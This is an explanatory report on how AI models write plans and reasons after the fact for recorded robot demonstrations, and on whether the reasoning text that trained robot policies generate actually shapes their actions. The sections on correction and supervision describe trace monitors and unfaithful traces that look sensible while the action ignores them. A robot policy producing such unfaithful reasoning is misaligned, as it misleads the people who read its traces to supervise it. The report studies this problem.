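# Reasoning labels written after the fact for robot demonstrations

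## Robot demonstrations and the missing reasons

A robot demonstration is a recorded run of a task, stored as images, robot states, actions and usually a short instruction. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a hand controller. Researchers use large collections of these recordings to train policies, the programs that turn observations into movements. Since 2024 they have also used other AI models to label existing recordings with a plan for the task, the current subtask and often a reason for the next movement. A policy trained on the labeled recordings generates similar text before it acts. Because the original demonstrations don't record the reasons for the movements, it is an open question whether this text helps the policy choose its actions.

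### What one run contains

*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 60,096 runs on a low-cost robot arm, the WidowX 250, mostly in toy kitchens and on tabletops. People performed 50,365 of them. The other 9,731 came from a scripted pick-and-place program that often failed.

In a run with the instruction "put carrot on plate", the operator moves a virtual-reality controller and the arm follows. Software saves a step five times a second. The average run has 38 steps, according to the project page of *BridgeData V2*, so reaching, grasping, carrying and letting go together take less than eight seconds on average.

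Each step holds up to four camera images, seven numbers for the state of the arm and seven for the action. Three of the action numbers describe the gripper's movement through space, three describe its rotation, and one describes whether it opens or closes. The instruction is stored with the step as text, and a few bookkeeping entries mark details such as the first and last step of the run. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists every field in one release of the data, and none is for recording the reason for an action.

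Suppose the operator lifts the gripper and swings it left during a demonstration. The operator may have been avoiding a bowl or correcting an overshoot, but the seven numbers are the same in both cases. Pauses are ambiguous too. Walke and colleagues noticed that several of the policies they trained reproduced the pauses in the demonstrations, and nothing in the data distinguishes a purposeful pause from a moment's hesitation. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *ARC* that existing datasets record what the robot did but omit the reasoning that made each action appropriate.

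In BridgeData, even the instructions were written after the demonstrations. The operators performed any feasible task in the scene in front of them and did not have to name it. Crowd workers later watched the runs and described the task, paying particular attention to where the moved objects ended up. A policy then receives these descriptions as commands. This is hindsight labelling, which means writing text with the recorded action or its outcome in view. Reasoning labels (the plans, subtasks and reasons that researchers attach to recorded steps) extend the practice from what the robot did to why it did it.

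### How a policy learns to copy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Across all the steps in the dataset, training raises p(a | o), the probability that the policy assigns to the operator's action *a* given the observation *o*, which here is the image and the instruction. The training objective has no term for finishing the task or for the operator's purpose.

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, begins as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text. Further training teaches it to output robot actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and a simple method of representing actions as text. The model was trained to output strings of integers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which software converted back into motion.

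*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the method for an open model with seven billion parameters. For each of the seven action numbers, this version divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles keeps rare extreme movements from stretching the scale. As an invented example, if sideways shifts ran from two centimetres left to two centimetres right, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide, and a shift of one centimetre to the left would fall in bin 64.

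A language model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, had only 100 entries reserved for additions, so Kim and colleagues overwrote the 256 least-used entries with the action bins. Each action then becomes seven tokens, which the model learns to predict the same way it learned to predict text. The training loss counted only the action tokens.

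Other VLAs do not use action tokens. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the model π0 adds a dedicated network, called an action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert produces continuous movements by flow matching, which refines random noise into an action in stages. A token-based VLA generates both text and movement with one network, but in a model with an action expert, the text can affect the movement only if the expert uses it.

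### Text first, then an action

A reasoning policy generates text between seeing and moving. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built one on top of OpenVLA. At each step it restates the task, lays out a plan, names the current subtask, gives a short movement phrase such as "move left", lists the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects in view, and then generates the action tokens. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per step and this policy generates about 350, which slows the robot unless the policy reuses parts of the text from one step to the next.

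With *z* for the text, the policy's output has the probability

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The first factor covers generating the text from the observation, and the second covers choosing an action given both the text and the observation. During training, *z* is a reasoning label, while on the robot it is text generated by the policy, called the reasoning trace.

The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every policy that outputs a text and an action. It holds even for a policy in which p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) whatever the text, meaning that the words make no difference at all. The observation appears in both factors, and the image therefore has a route to the action that bypasses the sentence. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compare this order, which they call think-then-act, with its reverse, decide-then-explain:

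p(a, z | o) = p(a | o) · p(z | a, o)

Here the explanation comes too late to affect the action it explains. If the text comes first, it can affect the action, but how much it does depends on training and has to be measured.

VLAs have to be trained to produce reasoning text because prompting them for it has not worked well. Large language models often reason usefully when told to think step by step, and Brohan and colleagues reported in 2023 that RT-2, in versions of up to 55 billion parameters, could use chain-of-thought reasoning to pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. Zawalski and colleagues judged that the smaller open models on which most VLAs are built could not do the same when prompted. Robot training made the problem worse, since OpenVLA lost its base model's ability to answer questions in conversation. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues likewise wrote in *Training Strategies for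 Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) that prompting alone usually fails to elicit such reasoning from a VLA. In October 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues were still fine-tuning policies to use reasoning text, on models with language components of about two and eight billion parameters.

This kind of training needs labels for a great many steps. Zawalski and colleagues called direct human annotation the gold standard but impractical at this scale, so they had pretrained models write the labels. By their count, BridgeData V2 contains more than 2.5 million steps. Assuming half a minute per step, which is rather quick for writing a plan and a justification, one person would need over 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to label them all.

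A hired annotator would describe the scene more reliably than a 2024 model, but would still be guessing the operator's purpose from a video. Only the operator could have reported that purpose, and a person who adjusts a wrist five times a second may not have had a reason in words.

### Choosing the movement or describing it

A policy receives an image with a cup on the left of the table. It generates the sentence "the cup is on the left, so move left", and the arm moves left. The network may have used the image to produce the sentence and then used the sentence to choose the direction. Or it may have used the image to produce the sentence and the direction separately, in which case the arm would have moved left even without the sentence.

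The same doubt applies to real traces. Zawalski and colleagues trained a policy that, given an instruction about a black bowl, generated text placing the bowl to the right of the robot, followed by "Move right". Everything in that trace was available from the picture. Puthumanaillam and colleagues observe that plans, object lists and movement directions can often be predicted from the image and instruction the policy already has. A network can therefore learn to produce correct text and correct actions without connecting the two.

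Watching ordinary runs can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that words and movement match. An experimenter can test them by changing "left" to "right" in the trace, keeping the image and everything else the same, and seeing where the arm goes. If it goes right, the action depends causally on the text, and if it still goes left, the image was enough. Intermediate results are also possible. The text might affect the action only when the image is ambiguous, or a plan might matter at the start of a task and hardly at all once the gripper has closed on the object.

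Which account is right matters a great deal to anyone who reads the text to supervise the robot. In one failure that Zawalski and colleagues describe, the instruction was to pick up a screwdriver. The trace identified a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm reached for the hammer. A person reading along could spot the error. But if a single misreading of the image produced both the wrong words and the wrong reach, the trace was a symptom of the fault, and on another occasion the words could be right while the arm still went to the hammer. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could state one plan and then deviate from it. They add that in practice the traces often correlate strongly with the actions, which is somewhat reassuring, though a shared cause would produce the same correlation.

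Correction depends even more directly on whether the reasoning text affects the action. Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt a run once with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy continued from the rewritten text. That can help only if p(a | z, o) depends on *z*. The same condition applies to automatic supervision. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) presents a monitor that reads a partly generated trace, estimates whether the reasoning will be correct, and steers the rest of the text before the policy produces an action. If the action does not depend on the text, such a monitor may be worse than none, because sensible text would reassure the supervisor about a movement that the text did not influence.

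### Three questions that often run together

Research on reasoning labels tends to mix three questions: whether the labels are true, whether training on them makes robots succeed more often, and whether the text a policy generates affects its actions. Readers can easily mistake evidence on one for evidence on the others.

Some parts of a label are easier to check than others. Anyone with the image can check whether the carrot is to the left of the gripper. A rationale, the part of a label that gives a reason, might say that the arm rose to clear the bowl, but the recording contains nothing to check the operator's purpose against. Software computes a movement label from the motion that the robot went on to make, so the label will match that motion almost by construction, even if it explains little.

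Training on reasoning text can raise a robot's success rate even if the policy doesn't use the text when it acts. Learning to name objects and locate the gripper may help the network extract better information from images, and that benefit would remain if the policy stopped generating text. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by training policies with reasoning text and then running them without it. On both simulated and real robot arms, the best of these policies beat ordinary VLAs trained without the text. A higher success rate after training on reasoning labels is therefore weak evidence that the trace guides the arm.

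Showing that the text influences the action requires separate evidence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments concern cars, distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy arrived at its action. The second property is faithfulness. The paper points out that a trace can be coherent, fit the scene and match the manoeuvre even though the policy computed the action without using it.

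A policy can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A policy trained on false labels might follow its text closely, so the false reasons would affect its movements. Another might learn from accurate labels and succeed more often because of them, but still choose every movement from the image alone.

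## The first large labelling pipeline, step by step

Whether a reasoning label is true depends a good deal on the information used to make it. Zawalski and colleagues were the first to write such labels for a robot dataset as large as BridgeData V2. They chained five pretrained models and added simple arithmetic on the robot's recorded positions. Labelling more than 2.5 million steps took seven days, or about four steps a second. One person would have needed ten working years.

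The labels have the same fields as the traces the trained policy generates, from the restated task to the object positions, and include short reasons for the subtask and the movement phrase.

### Describing the scene and boxing the objects

The pipeline first gives an image and the instruction to a Prismatic model with seven billion parameters, which writes a description of the scene. Prismatic is a family of open vision-language models. OpenVLA, the policy that later learns from the labels, is a fine-tuned Prismatic model.

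Software joins the description to the instruction and gives the combined text, along with the image, to Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a text mentions. Older detectors had a fixed list of categories. Grounding DINO returns a set of boxes, each matched to a phrase in the text, with one confidence score for the box and another for the match. Zawalski and colleagues kept a detection if the box scored above 0.3 and the match above 0.2. Both scores run to 1, so these thresholds are low, which favours finding most of the objects over being sure of each one.

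A mistake in the description affects several later steps. If neither the description nor the instruction mentions a bowl, Grounding DINO has no word to match to a box, so the label lists no bowl. The same description goes to the language model that writes the reasons, so that model gets no information about the bowl either, even if the operator steered around it for half the run.

### Movement phrases and their origin in RT-H

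The movement phrases come from an earlier paper, *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which trained a policy to predict a phrase such as "move arm forward" from the image and the task, and then to predict the action from the image, the task and the phrase. This required a phrase for every step of 100,000 demonstrations. But human annotators used inconsistent wording, mislabelled the moments when one movement changed to another, and misjudged the robot's direction because of the camera angle. GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model of the time, did not produce reasonable phrases either.

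Belkhale and colleagues computed the phrases from the robot's motion data. Each robot action consisted of nine numbers: three for the arm's position, three for its rotation, two for the wheeled base and one for the gripper. The software matches each number to a direction in words, drops any below a "small action" threshold, and joins the rest, largest first. If the arm is mostly moving forward while starting to grasp, the phrase is "move arm forward and close gripper". More than 2,500 phrases are possible, but only about 256 were actively used.

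A phrase computed from the action reveals much of the action. Belkhale and colleagues measured this effect with the mean squared error of predicted actions on held-out kitchen demonstrations. RT-2, which uses no phrases, had an error of 30.2. Their own policy had an error of 24.9 when it predicted the phrase itself, and 17.9 when they supplied the phrase from the label. The last figure needs careful interpretation because nobody can supply that phrase on a working robot, where the motion it summarises hasn't happened yet.

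Zawalski and colleagues adapted the method to BridgeData. Their software compares the robot's state at a given step with its state four steps later, or 0.8 seconds at five steps a second. A component adds a word or two to the phrase only if it changes by more than 0.03 (three centimetres for position). The scheme covers six kinds of movement (forward or backward, left or right, up or down, tilting, rotating, and opening or closing the gripper). Each can go either way or be absent, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible labels. The appendix lists 54 of them with their frequencies, and "stop" accounts for 26.9%.

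The arm may be moving during a step labelled "stop". If it moves 2.9 centimetres forward, 2.9 to the left and 2.9 up, it has travelled five centimetres, but the label is still "stop" because no component has passed the threshold. Slow alignment just before a grasp can easily get the same label, and that is often the part of a task where a real reason would be most useful. The pipeline labelled 26.9% of 2.5 million steps "stop", and a language model then had to explain these roughly 670,000 labels.

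The look-ahead also makes labels appear before the events they describe. If the fingers close between steps 20 and 21, the software compares the open gripper at step 17 with the closed one at step 21 and labels step 17 "close gripper", even though the fingers are still open and perhaps still moving into place. Steps 18, 19 and 20 get the same label.

### Finding the gripper in the image

The robot's state gives the gripper's position in three dimensions, but the label needs a pixel. A detector called OWLv2 and a segmentation model called SAM, which outlines the pixels belonging to an object, locate the gripper in the images of a run. Software pairs each detected pixel position (u, v) with the recorded position (x, y, z) and looks for a camera projection that links them:

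w · (u, v, 1) = P · (x, y, z, 1)

P is a 3×4 matrix, and w is a scale factor that depends on distance from the camera. The overall scale of P doesn't matter, so it has eleven unknowns. Each pair gives two equations, so six good pairs are enough, and an average run of 38 steps can provide many more.

Some of the detections will be wrong and would skew an ordinary fit. Zawalski and colleagues therefore used RANSAC, which repeatedly fits P to a small random sample of pairs, counts how many of the other pairs agree with the result, and keeps the fit that the most pairs agree with. The label then uses the projected position at each step instead of the raw detection, which gives a sensible pixel even when an object hides the gripper. If the gripper stays close to one plane throughout a run, however, the data constrain the fit poorly, and the projection may drift in the direction perpendicular to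 that plane.

They fitted a new projection for every run. BridgeData makes this necessary because Walke and colleagues changed the camera poses and shifted the workspace relative to the robot every 50 runs.

### The prompt that asks for reasons

Gemini 1.0, a language model from Google, wrote the restated task, the plan, the subtasks and the reasons. Zawalski and colleagues print the whole prompt in an appendix.

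The prompt begins by casting Gemini as a researcher who has trained an "optimal" policy for a robot arm, and it states that the robot completed the task in the instruction. It also includes the scene description and a numbered list with one movement phrase for each step of the run. Gemini's job is to annotate the run with the reasoning that justifies each action chosen. That reasoning should include the premises that determine the direction of each move, such as the locations of relevant objects and any obstacles to avoid, and it should be consistent with the task and the trajectory the robot executed.

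The opening claims cannot safely be assumed for this dataset. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), which adapts part of BridgeData V2 for a different purpose, notes that the dataset has no success labels and keeps its demonstrations without filtering them by measured success. The scripted program in Walke and colleagues' dataset also failed often. Some of its runs probably went to Gemini, because Zawalski and colleagues count more than 2.5 million steps. At 38 steps per demonstration, the human demonstrations come to about 1.9 million steps and the full dataset to about 2.3 million.

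In a scripted run, the gripper might close beside the carrot, lift nothing, travel to the plate and open. The list of moves would look just like that of a successful run. Because Gemini has been told that the task succeeded, it would probably write that the robot now holds the carrot and should carry it to the plate. A policy trained on that step would learn to report that it is holding a carrot when its gripper is empty.

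Telling Gemini that the policy was optimal also causes a less obvious problem in successful runs. When an operator swings too far to the left and comes back, the second movement corrects a mistake. An optimal policy doesn't make mistakes, so the prompt makes Gemini less likely to give that explanation and more likely to invent a purpose for both movements.

Requiring the reason to match the movement is sensible. Otherwise, a language model might well generate a reason for going right at a step where the arm went left, and the policy would learn text that contradicts its own action. But because each label had to match the movement, the match isn't evidence that the reason is correct.

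### Reasons from a model without the images

Zawalski and colleagues report that Gemini received the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. The printed prompt is all text and does not mention any frames, so Gemini seems to have explained 2.5 million movements without an image of any of them.

It also lacked the measurements that the pipeline makes elsewhere. Grounding DINO's box for the carrot and the projected pixel of the gripper would together have shown which side of the gripper the carrot was on, but Zawalski and colleagues list neither among the inputs. The robot's recorded state would not have been enough, because it gives the position of the gripper and of nothing else in the scene.

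The scene description could supply some of the missing spatial information, such as that the carrot is to the left of the plate. But the reason for a movement usually depends on where the carrot is relative to the gripper, which moves at every step. If the description doesn't help, Gemini has to rely mainly on the list of moves. The arm went left twice, then down, and then closed its fingers, so Gemini can infer that the carrot was on the left. It then writes that the arm should move left because the carrot is to the left of the gripper.

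The pipeline inferred the carrot's position from the movement, but the finished label reads as if the position were the reason for the movement. A reader can't tell this from the wording, because an annotator who had looked at the image could have written the same sentence.

The method has a fair defence, because Gemini had decent evidence of where the object was. It had the whole list of moves, including the grasp. Operators mostly move towards the thing they are about to pick up, and a successful grasp shows where it was. A person who watched only the gripper's path would reason the same way and often be right. Where Gemini was right, its sentence is as good a training target as one written from the image. The policy does receive the image, so it can learn a real link between carrots on the left and movements to the left. Zawalski and colleagues report that training on the labels raised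 OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on difficult tasks.

When the arm is not moving towards its target, as in detours, overshoots, hesitations and the scripted program's randomised motions, the inferred position is likely to be wrong, because it will lie in the direction the arm moved. Training on these labels then teaches the policy to make false statements about the image that match its next movement. This makes the policy's own traces hard to interpret, since "the carrot is to the left" may describe where the carrot is or may only predict that the arm will move left.

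Belkhale and colleagues had given a related warning a few months earlier. They did not expect a language model to make sense of spatial directions, or of the right moment for a grasp, from a written description of the scene alone. Zawalski and colleagues avoided the most serious part of this problem by computing the directions and giving them to Gemini. The warning still applies to the explanations, which require the same understanding of where things are.

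### One step from raw numbers to finished label

An invented step shows how the parts fit together. It is step 12 of 38 in a run with the instruction "put carrot on plate". Zawalski and colleagues do not give the signs of the axes in their appendix, so this example assumes that x increases forwards, y to the robot's left and z upwards, all in metres. The camera looks over the robot's shoulder, so the robot's left is on the left of the image.

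The recorded gripper position is (0.280, −0.040, 0.150) at step 12 and (0.288, 0.012, 0.138) at step 16. The difference is (+0.008, +0.052, −0.012), so the arm has moved 0.8 centimetres forward, 5.2 to the left and 1.2 down. The rotation numbers change by no more than 0.01 and the gripper stays open. Only the movement to the left exceeds 0.03, so the phrase is "move left" and omits the slight descent towards the table. If the arm had moved only 2.8 centimetres to the left in that time, the phrase would have been "stop".

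Gemini receives "move left" as item 12 in a list with the other 37 phrases. The remaining fields come from the image and the fitted projection. Positions in the table are in pixels from the top left of an image 256 pixels wide, and a box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges.

| Field | Text in the invented label | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot on the plate. | Gemini's inference from the instruction, the scene description and all the moves |
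| Plan | Reach the carrot, grasp it, carry it to the plate, release it. | The same |
| Subtask, with reason | The gripper has not reached the carrot yet, so reach the carrot. | The same |
| Reason for the movement | The carrot is to the left of the gripper. | The same |
| Movement phrase | Move left. | The robot's positions at steps 12 and 16 |
| Gripper | [141, 98] | The robot's position at step 12, through a projection fitted to the run |
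| Objects | Carrot [70, 120, 104, 139], plate [150, 130, 205, 170] | The image, with words from the instruction and the scene description |

This label happens to be coherent. The carrot's box ends at column 104 and the gripper is at column 141, so the carrot really is to the left of the gripper.

Now suppose the carrot lay straight ahead, behind a bowl, and the operator went left to get around the bowl. The positions at steps 12 and 16 could be the same as before, and the phrase would still be "move left". If the scene description omitted the bowl, Gemini would have the same evidence and could write the same reason. But the carrot's box would span roughly columns 124 to 158, in line with the gripper, so the label would give the carrot's position correctly in its box and wrongly in its sentence. Zawalski and colleagues do not describe a step that checks the sentence against the box, though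 the pipeline produces both and the comparison would take little compute.

### Which fields depend on what happened next

On their project page, Zawalski and colleagues divide the fields by purpose. The task, plan and subtask are meant to make the model "think carefully", and the movement phrase, gripper position and object boxes are meant to make it "look carefully". If the fields are grouped by what they are made from instead, the movement phrase belongs with the task, plan and subtask. The software computed it from the following 0.8 seconds, so it can't be determined from the current image, and a policy that generates "move left" is predicting what the operator would have done.

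Two runs that are identical up to step 12 illustrate the difference. In the first, the operator continues left and picks up the carrot. In the second, the operator stops, goes back to the right and picks up a spoon, and a crowd worker later writes an instruction about the spoon. At step 12, the image and the gripper's position are the same in both runs, and so is the gripper's pixel location, apart from small errors in fitting the projection. The boxes will be nearly the same, with some variation because the detector searches for the words in the instruction. But the movement phrase, subtask and reasons differ because the software and Gemini based them on what came afterwards.

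Some of that difference is legitimate. On the robot, a person gives the instruction in advance, so a policy can fairly use it to decide between the carrot and the spoon. The plan mostly follows from that instruction. The reasons are harder to justify, because Gemini inferred them from the later moves but they are worded as observations about the present scene.

The fields also differ as evidence about a trained policy. It is not very surprising if a policy's actions closely follow its movement phrase, because the phrase in every training example coarsely summarized the motion that followed. This doesn't show that the policy uses the sentence about the carrot, which may have had no effect of its own. A test that changes a whole trace at once can't separate the effect of the phrase from that of the sentence.

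The labels are public, so other researchers can use individual fields. The team behind them, which publishes under the name Embodied Chain of Thought, put them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024 as *embodied_features_bridge*, a single 1.4-gigabyte file under a permissive licence. *H-VLA* (2026), which describes a robot policy trained on all of BridgeData V2, uses only the gripper positions from this file, to correct the camera calibration for several tasks. The gripper positions are a sensible choice because they come from measured robot states and a geometric fit, and anyone can check them by drawing a dot on the picture. In February 2026 the team posted a second set of labels for the same recordings.

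## Later pipelines and the accuracy of their labels

In one BridgeData frame, the gripper has started to grasp a silver pot cover, but the label by Zawalski and colleagues still gives the subtask as moving to the cover. *EMMA-X* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2025) prints this example and attributes the error to the lack of images, since Gemini had to guess from text alone when the reaching ended. Most later pipelines show the labelling model some images, and several don't rely on it for the timing. Some teams also had people check a sample of the labels, but they checked objects, actions and timing, not the operator's reasons.

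### Cutting a run into segments first

Emma-X is a policy trained on new labels for about 60,000 BridgeData runs. Sun and colleagues first asked Gemini to label individual frames and got noisy results, probably because a single frame gives too little context. They then cut each run into segments in which the arm does roughly the same thing throughout, and asked Gemini for one subtask and one reason per segment.

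A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN does most of the cutting. It groups steps that lie close together and treats stragglers as noise, which helps with the small wobbles of a human operator. The distance between steps *i* and *j* is

d(i, j) = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ + λ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + β|tᵢ − tⱼ|

where *p* is the gripper's position, *r* its orientation and *t* the time, with λ = 1 and β = 0.03. The time term separates two visits to the same place, such as passing over the pot before and after fetching its cover. A new segment starts wherever the cluster changes or the gripper opens or closes. The average run has 6.9 segments of 5.5 frames, each lasting about a second.

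Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the images of every segment in order, along with the instruction. In the pot-cover run, a new segment starts when the fingers close, and Gemini correctly names it "Grasping the pot cover". The recorded gripper state now determines when the grasp starts, so the label can be late only if Gemini misnames a whole segment.

Sun and colleagues kept two features of the older prompt. They told Gemini that the robot had completed the task, which was not true of every run, and asked for a "justification" of each subtask. For the segment in which the robot carries the cover, Gemini added that the robot must avoid collisions with other objects, which could reasonably be said of almost any run in a toy kitchen.

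Emma-X also changed the movement phrases. In Zawalski and colleagues' labels, each phrase described the next 0.8 seconds of movement. Emma-X's phrases cover the movement up to the end of the current segment and give the distance, as in "move left 73 steps". The labels also include the pixel that the gripper will occupy when the next segment begins. Sun and colleagues wanted the policy to aim for a destination before choosing its next small movement. These labels contain more information about the future than the older ones did, since a phrase at the start of a segment already reflects where the operator had moved the gripper by the end of it.

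According to Sun and colleagues, segmenting demonstrations and using images significantly reduce invented reasoning. They support this with side-by-side examples and the success rates of trained robots. They did not publish a count of wrong labels or an audit of the rationales, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Labels only between subtasks

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer labels because its policy generates text only at a few moments, such as after finishing a subtask, and otherwise acts on the text it already has. For each task, the researchers write a plan with K ordered subtasks. Gemini 2.5 receives this plan with 32 frames spread evenly over the run and marks K + 1 intervals, one before the first subtask and one after each subtask. Under the prompt's rules, the previous subtask must be visibly complete and the next must not have begun, and the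 gripper should be open, empty and away from the table.

Gemini then describes the middle frame of each interval, focusing on where the relevant objects are. Software fills in the rest from the plan. In a cooking task, once the robot has poured the oil, the history lists that subtask as done, and the next step is to pour in the tomatoes and egg.

Because the plan comes from the people who designed the task, this method removes much of the guesswork about purpose. The label "Now I need to: Pour the oil into the cooking machine" probably describes what the operator intended to do next. But the method only works for tasks planned in advance, and it doesn't give reasons for individual movements.

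Lin, Nai and colleagues also recorded recoveries from failure. In some runs, the oil bottle slips and the operator grasps it again. The label describes the slip and gives a firmer grasp as the next step. Zawalski and colleagues' prompt called the policy "optimal", which made such a label unlikely.

In *Plug-and-Think*, Wei, Wen and colleagues returned to BridgeData to make their Bridge-CoT dataset. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the instruction and one randomly chosen image from each run, but not the robot's motion. The model listed the objects, the relations between them and a short series of subgoals, such as "grasp black_bowl". Without the motion, it could not infer the bowl's position from the robot's moves or explain why the arm went left at a particular step. After filtering, 38,660 labels remained, each covering a single image.

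Other teams have added instructions to the prompt to prevent particular errors. The prompt in *EgoSteer* (2026), written for a robot hand with coloured tape on its fingertips, states that the tips are not tools and forbids any mention of a "hot knife" or "pliers". It also defines the task name as the "absolute ground truth" for which object the hand is manipulating and how. This should stop the labelling model from calling a sponge a towel, but if an operator picks up the wrong object, the label will probably still name the object in the task name.

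### One call for each of 978,743 runs

The largest set of labels comes from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which presents a policy called ERVLA. The set covers 978,743 runs totaling 2,592.5 hours and has 226.3 million samples, roughly one per recorded frame. About 205 million come from AgiBot World, a dataset of two-armed robots, and only 1.43 million from BridgeData.

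At this scale, calling a large model for every frame would be very expensive and could produce different plans for nearly identical images. The ERVLA pipeline instead calls Qwen3.5-397B once per run, which averages 231 frames. Software first measures how much the arm's position, rotation and gripper change between frames. It proposes a boundary between subtasks when the gripper opens or closes, when the arm stops for a sustained period, or when the arm goes from approaching an object to manipulating it. Qwen receives the instruction, selected frames and these proposals, and returns a goal, a plan, the subtasks and the reasons for them.

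Every frame in the run gets the same goal and plan, plus the subtask of its segment. In a long segment, only anchor frames get their own detailed reasoning, and the frames around them reuse it. This keeps the text consistent, but it may not fit the frame it is attached to.

A sample label printed in the paper shows the problem. It comes from LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks labelled in the same format, and the subtask is to approach the knob of a stove. The stated reason is that the robot needs to lower its arm, but the movement phrase for the same frame is "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and the ten future gripper positions run sideways across the image without dropping. Both could be true, since the arm must come down at some point, but a policy trained on this sample learns to give a reason for moving down and then move left.

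Software computes the movement phrases from the chunk of actions that follows each frame. For BridgeData, the action horizon is five steps, or one second. The software adds up the motion, drops small components and writes the rest with distances, such as "move left 9 cm", followed by what the gripper does. The chunk ends early at a subtask boundary, so if closing the gripper starts a new subtask, the frames before it no longer get the phrase "close gripper". This corrects one of the faults in the older labels, but a distance in centimetres reveals more of the coming action than "move left" did.

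The boxes come from an object detector called LLMDet, which searches for words from the instruction, the plan and the subtasks, and from objects already proposed in the images. Boxes detected separately in every frame tend to jump even when the image barely changes, so the pipeline adds them only on key frames or at fixed intervals and omits them when the detector is unreliable. The paper calls the damage from such unstable labels "CoT contamination" (CoT is short for chain of thought). In its training experiments, gripper positions and boxes could lower success.

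### From a recorded position to a pixel

Zawalski and colleagues used a detector to find the gripper in images and fitted a camera projection to the detections. When a dataset includes camera calibration, the ERVLA pipeline skips the detector and calculates the gripper's pixel position from the robot's own measurements.

The robot's state gives the position and orientation of its hand. Adding the known offset from the hand to the fingertips gives the position of the fingertips in the room. The software then re-expresses that position from the camera's point of view, as X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres in front of the lens. The pixel is

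u = fₓ · X/Z + cₓ

v = f_y · Y/Z + c_y

where fₓ and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels and (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the image. Dividing by Z makes distant things move less across the picture than near ones.

As an invented example, take a camera 0.40 metres behind the robot's base and 0.35 metres above the table, facing straight ahead. The fingertips are 0.40 metres in front of the base, 0.10 metres to the left and 0.20 metres above the table. From the camera, that makes X = −0.10, Y = 0.15 and Z = 0.80. With a focal length of 640 pixels and an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high,

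u = 640 × (−0.10 / 0.80) + 320 = 240

v = 640 × (0.15 / 0.80) + 240 = 360

The software rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1,000 and stores the point as (375, 750).

The software doesn't have to find anything in the picture, so a hidden or blurred gripper no longer causes errors. It discards points that fall behind the camera or outside the image, or that jump unrealistically between neighbouring frames. The remaining weakness is the calibration. If the recorded camera position in the example were two centimetres off to one side, u would be wrong by 16 pixels. The error would be similar from one frame to the next, so the software wouldn't discard these points as jumps.

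Other filters remove runs with missing images or invalid robot states, and remove boxes that are tiny or geometrically impossible. Another removes reasoning text that is empty or inconsistent with the observations, but the paper does not explain how the software detects inconsistency. The paper's description of the pipeline also reports no audit of the rationales, so the largest collection of reasons for robot movements comes without an error rate for those reasons.

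### What people found when they checked

Three projects checked smaller sets of labels in more detail. Lu and Pan (2026), in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, used motion data to split runs into phases, much as Emma-X does, and had GPT-5.5 describe what the body and each arm were doing in each one. Nine reviewers then watched runs from 29 real tasks and judged whether each description was fair. For *Physical Words* (2026), GPT assigned short action names to stages of demonstrations, and people labelled a random sample by hand for comparison. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) used simulated runs, in which the simulator supplies the object's name, and its authors reviewed some of the names.

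| Labels | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Nai and colleagues | Intervals between subtasks, one cooking task | 81.5% correct |
| | Scene descriptions, same task | 83.3% reasonable |
| Lu and Pan | Time divisions | 90.5% fair |
| | Descriptions of the robot's body | 90.7% fair |
| | Descriptions of the arms | 78.7% fair |
| *Physical Words* | Action names, 500 examples | 95% matched |
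| *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* | Object names, 50 segments | 48 agreed |
| Wei and colleagues | Objects and plans, over 1,900 labels | No observable errors |

Lu and Pan's results support the decision to take boundaries from motion data, because reviewers accepted the timing more often than the descriptions. The gap was widest for tasks such as folding clothes, where they accepted 96.2% of the time divisions but only 66.0% of the descriptions. Even the 78.7% acceptance rate for arm labels somewhat overstates the labels' accuracy. All three reviewers of a clip accepted the arm label in only 56.7% of cases, and the three reviewers with annotation experience were stricter than the other six. Reviewers also saw each description before judging it, which is an easier test than comparing it with one they had written themselves.

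Lu and Pan ran GPT-5.5 three times on identical input for five of the tasks. The model always gave the same answer about which object each hand held, but it chose the same verb for the left arm in only 63.0% of phases. Some of that variation must be harmless, since "reach" and "extend" can describe the same movement.

Agreement on 48 of 50 segments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%, because the sample is small. Zero errors in more than 1,900 labels would ordinarily put the error rate below about 0.2%, far lower than any other in the table. Wei and colleagues' format probably helps, because loose descriptions such as a bowl being "near" a plate are hard to get wrong. A lenient check could also produce this result.

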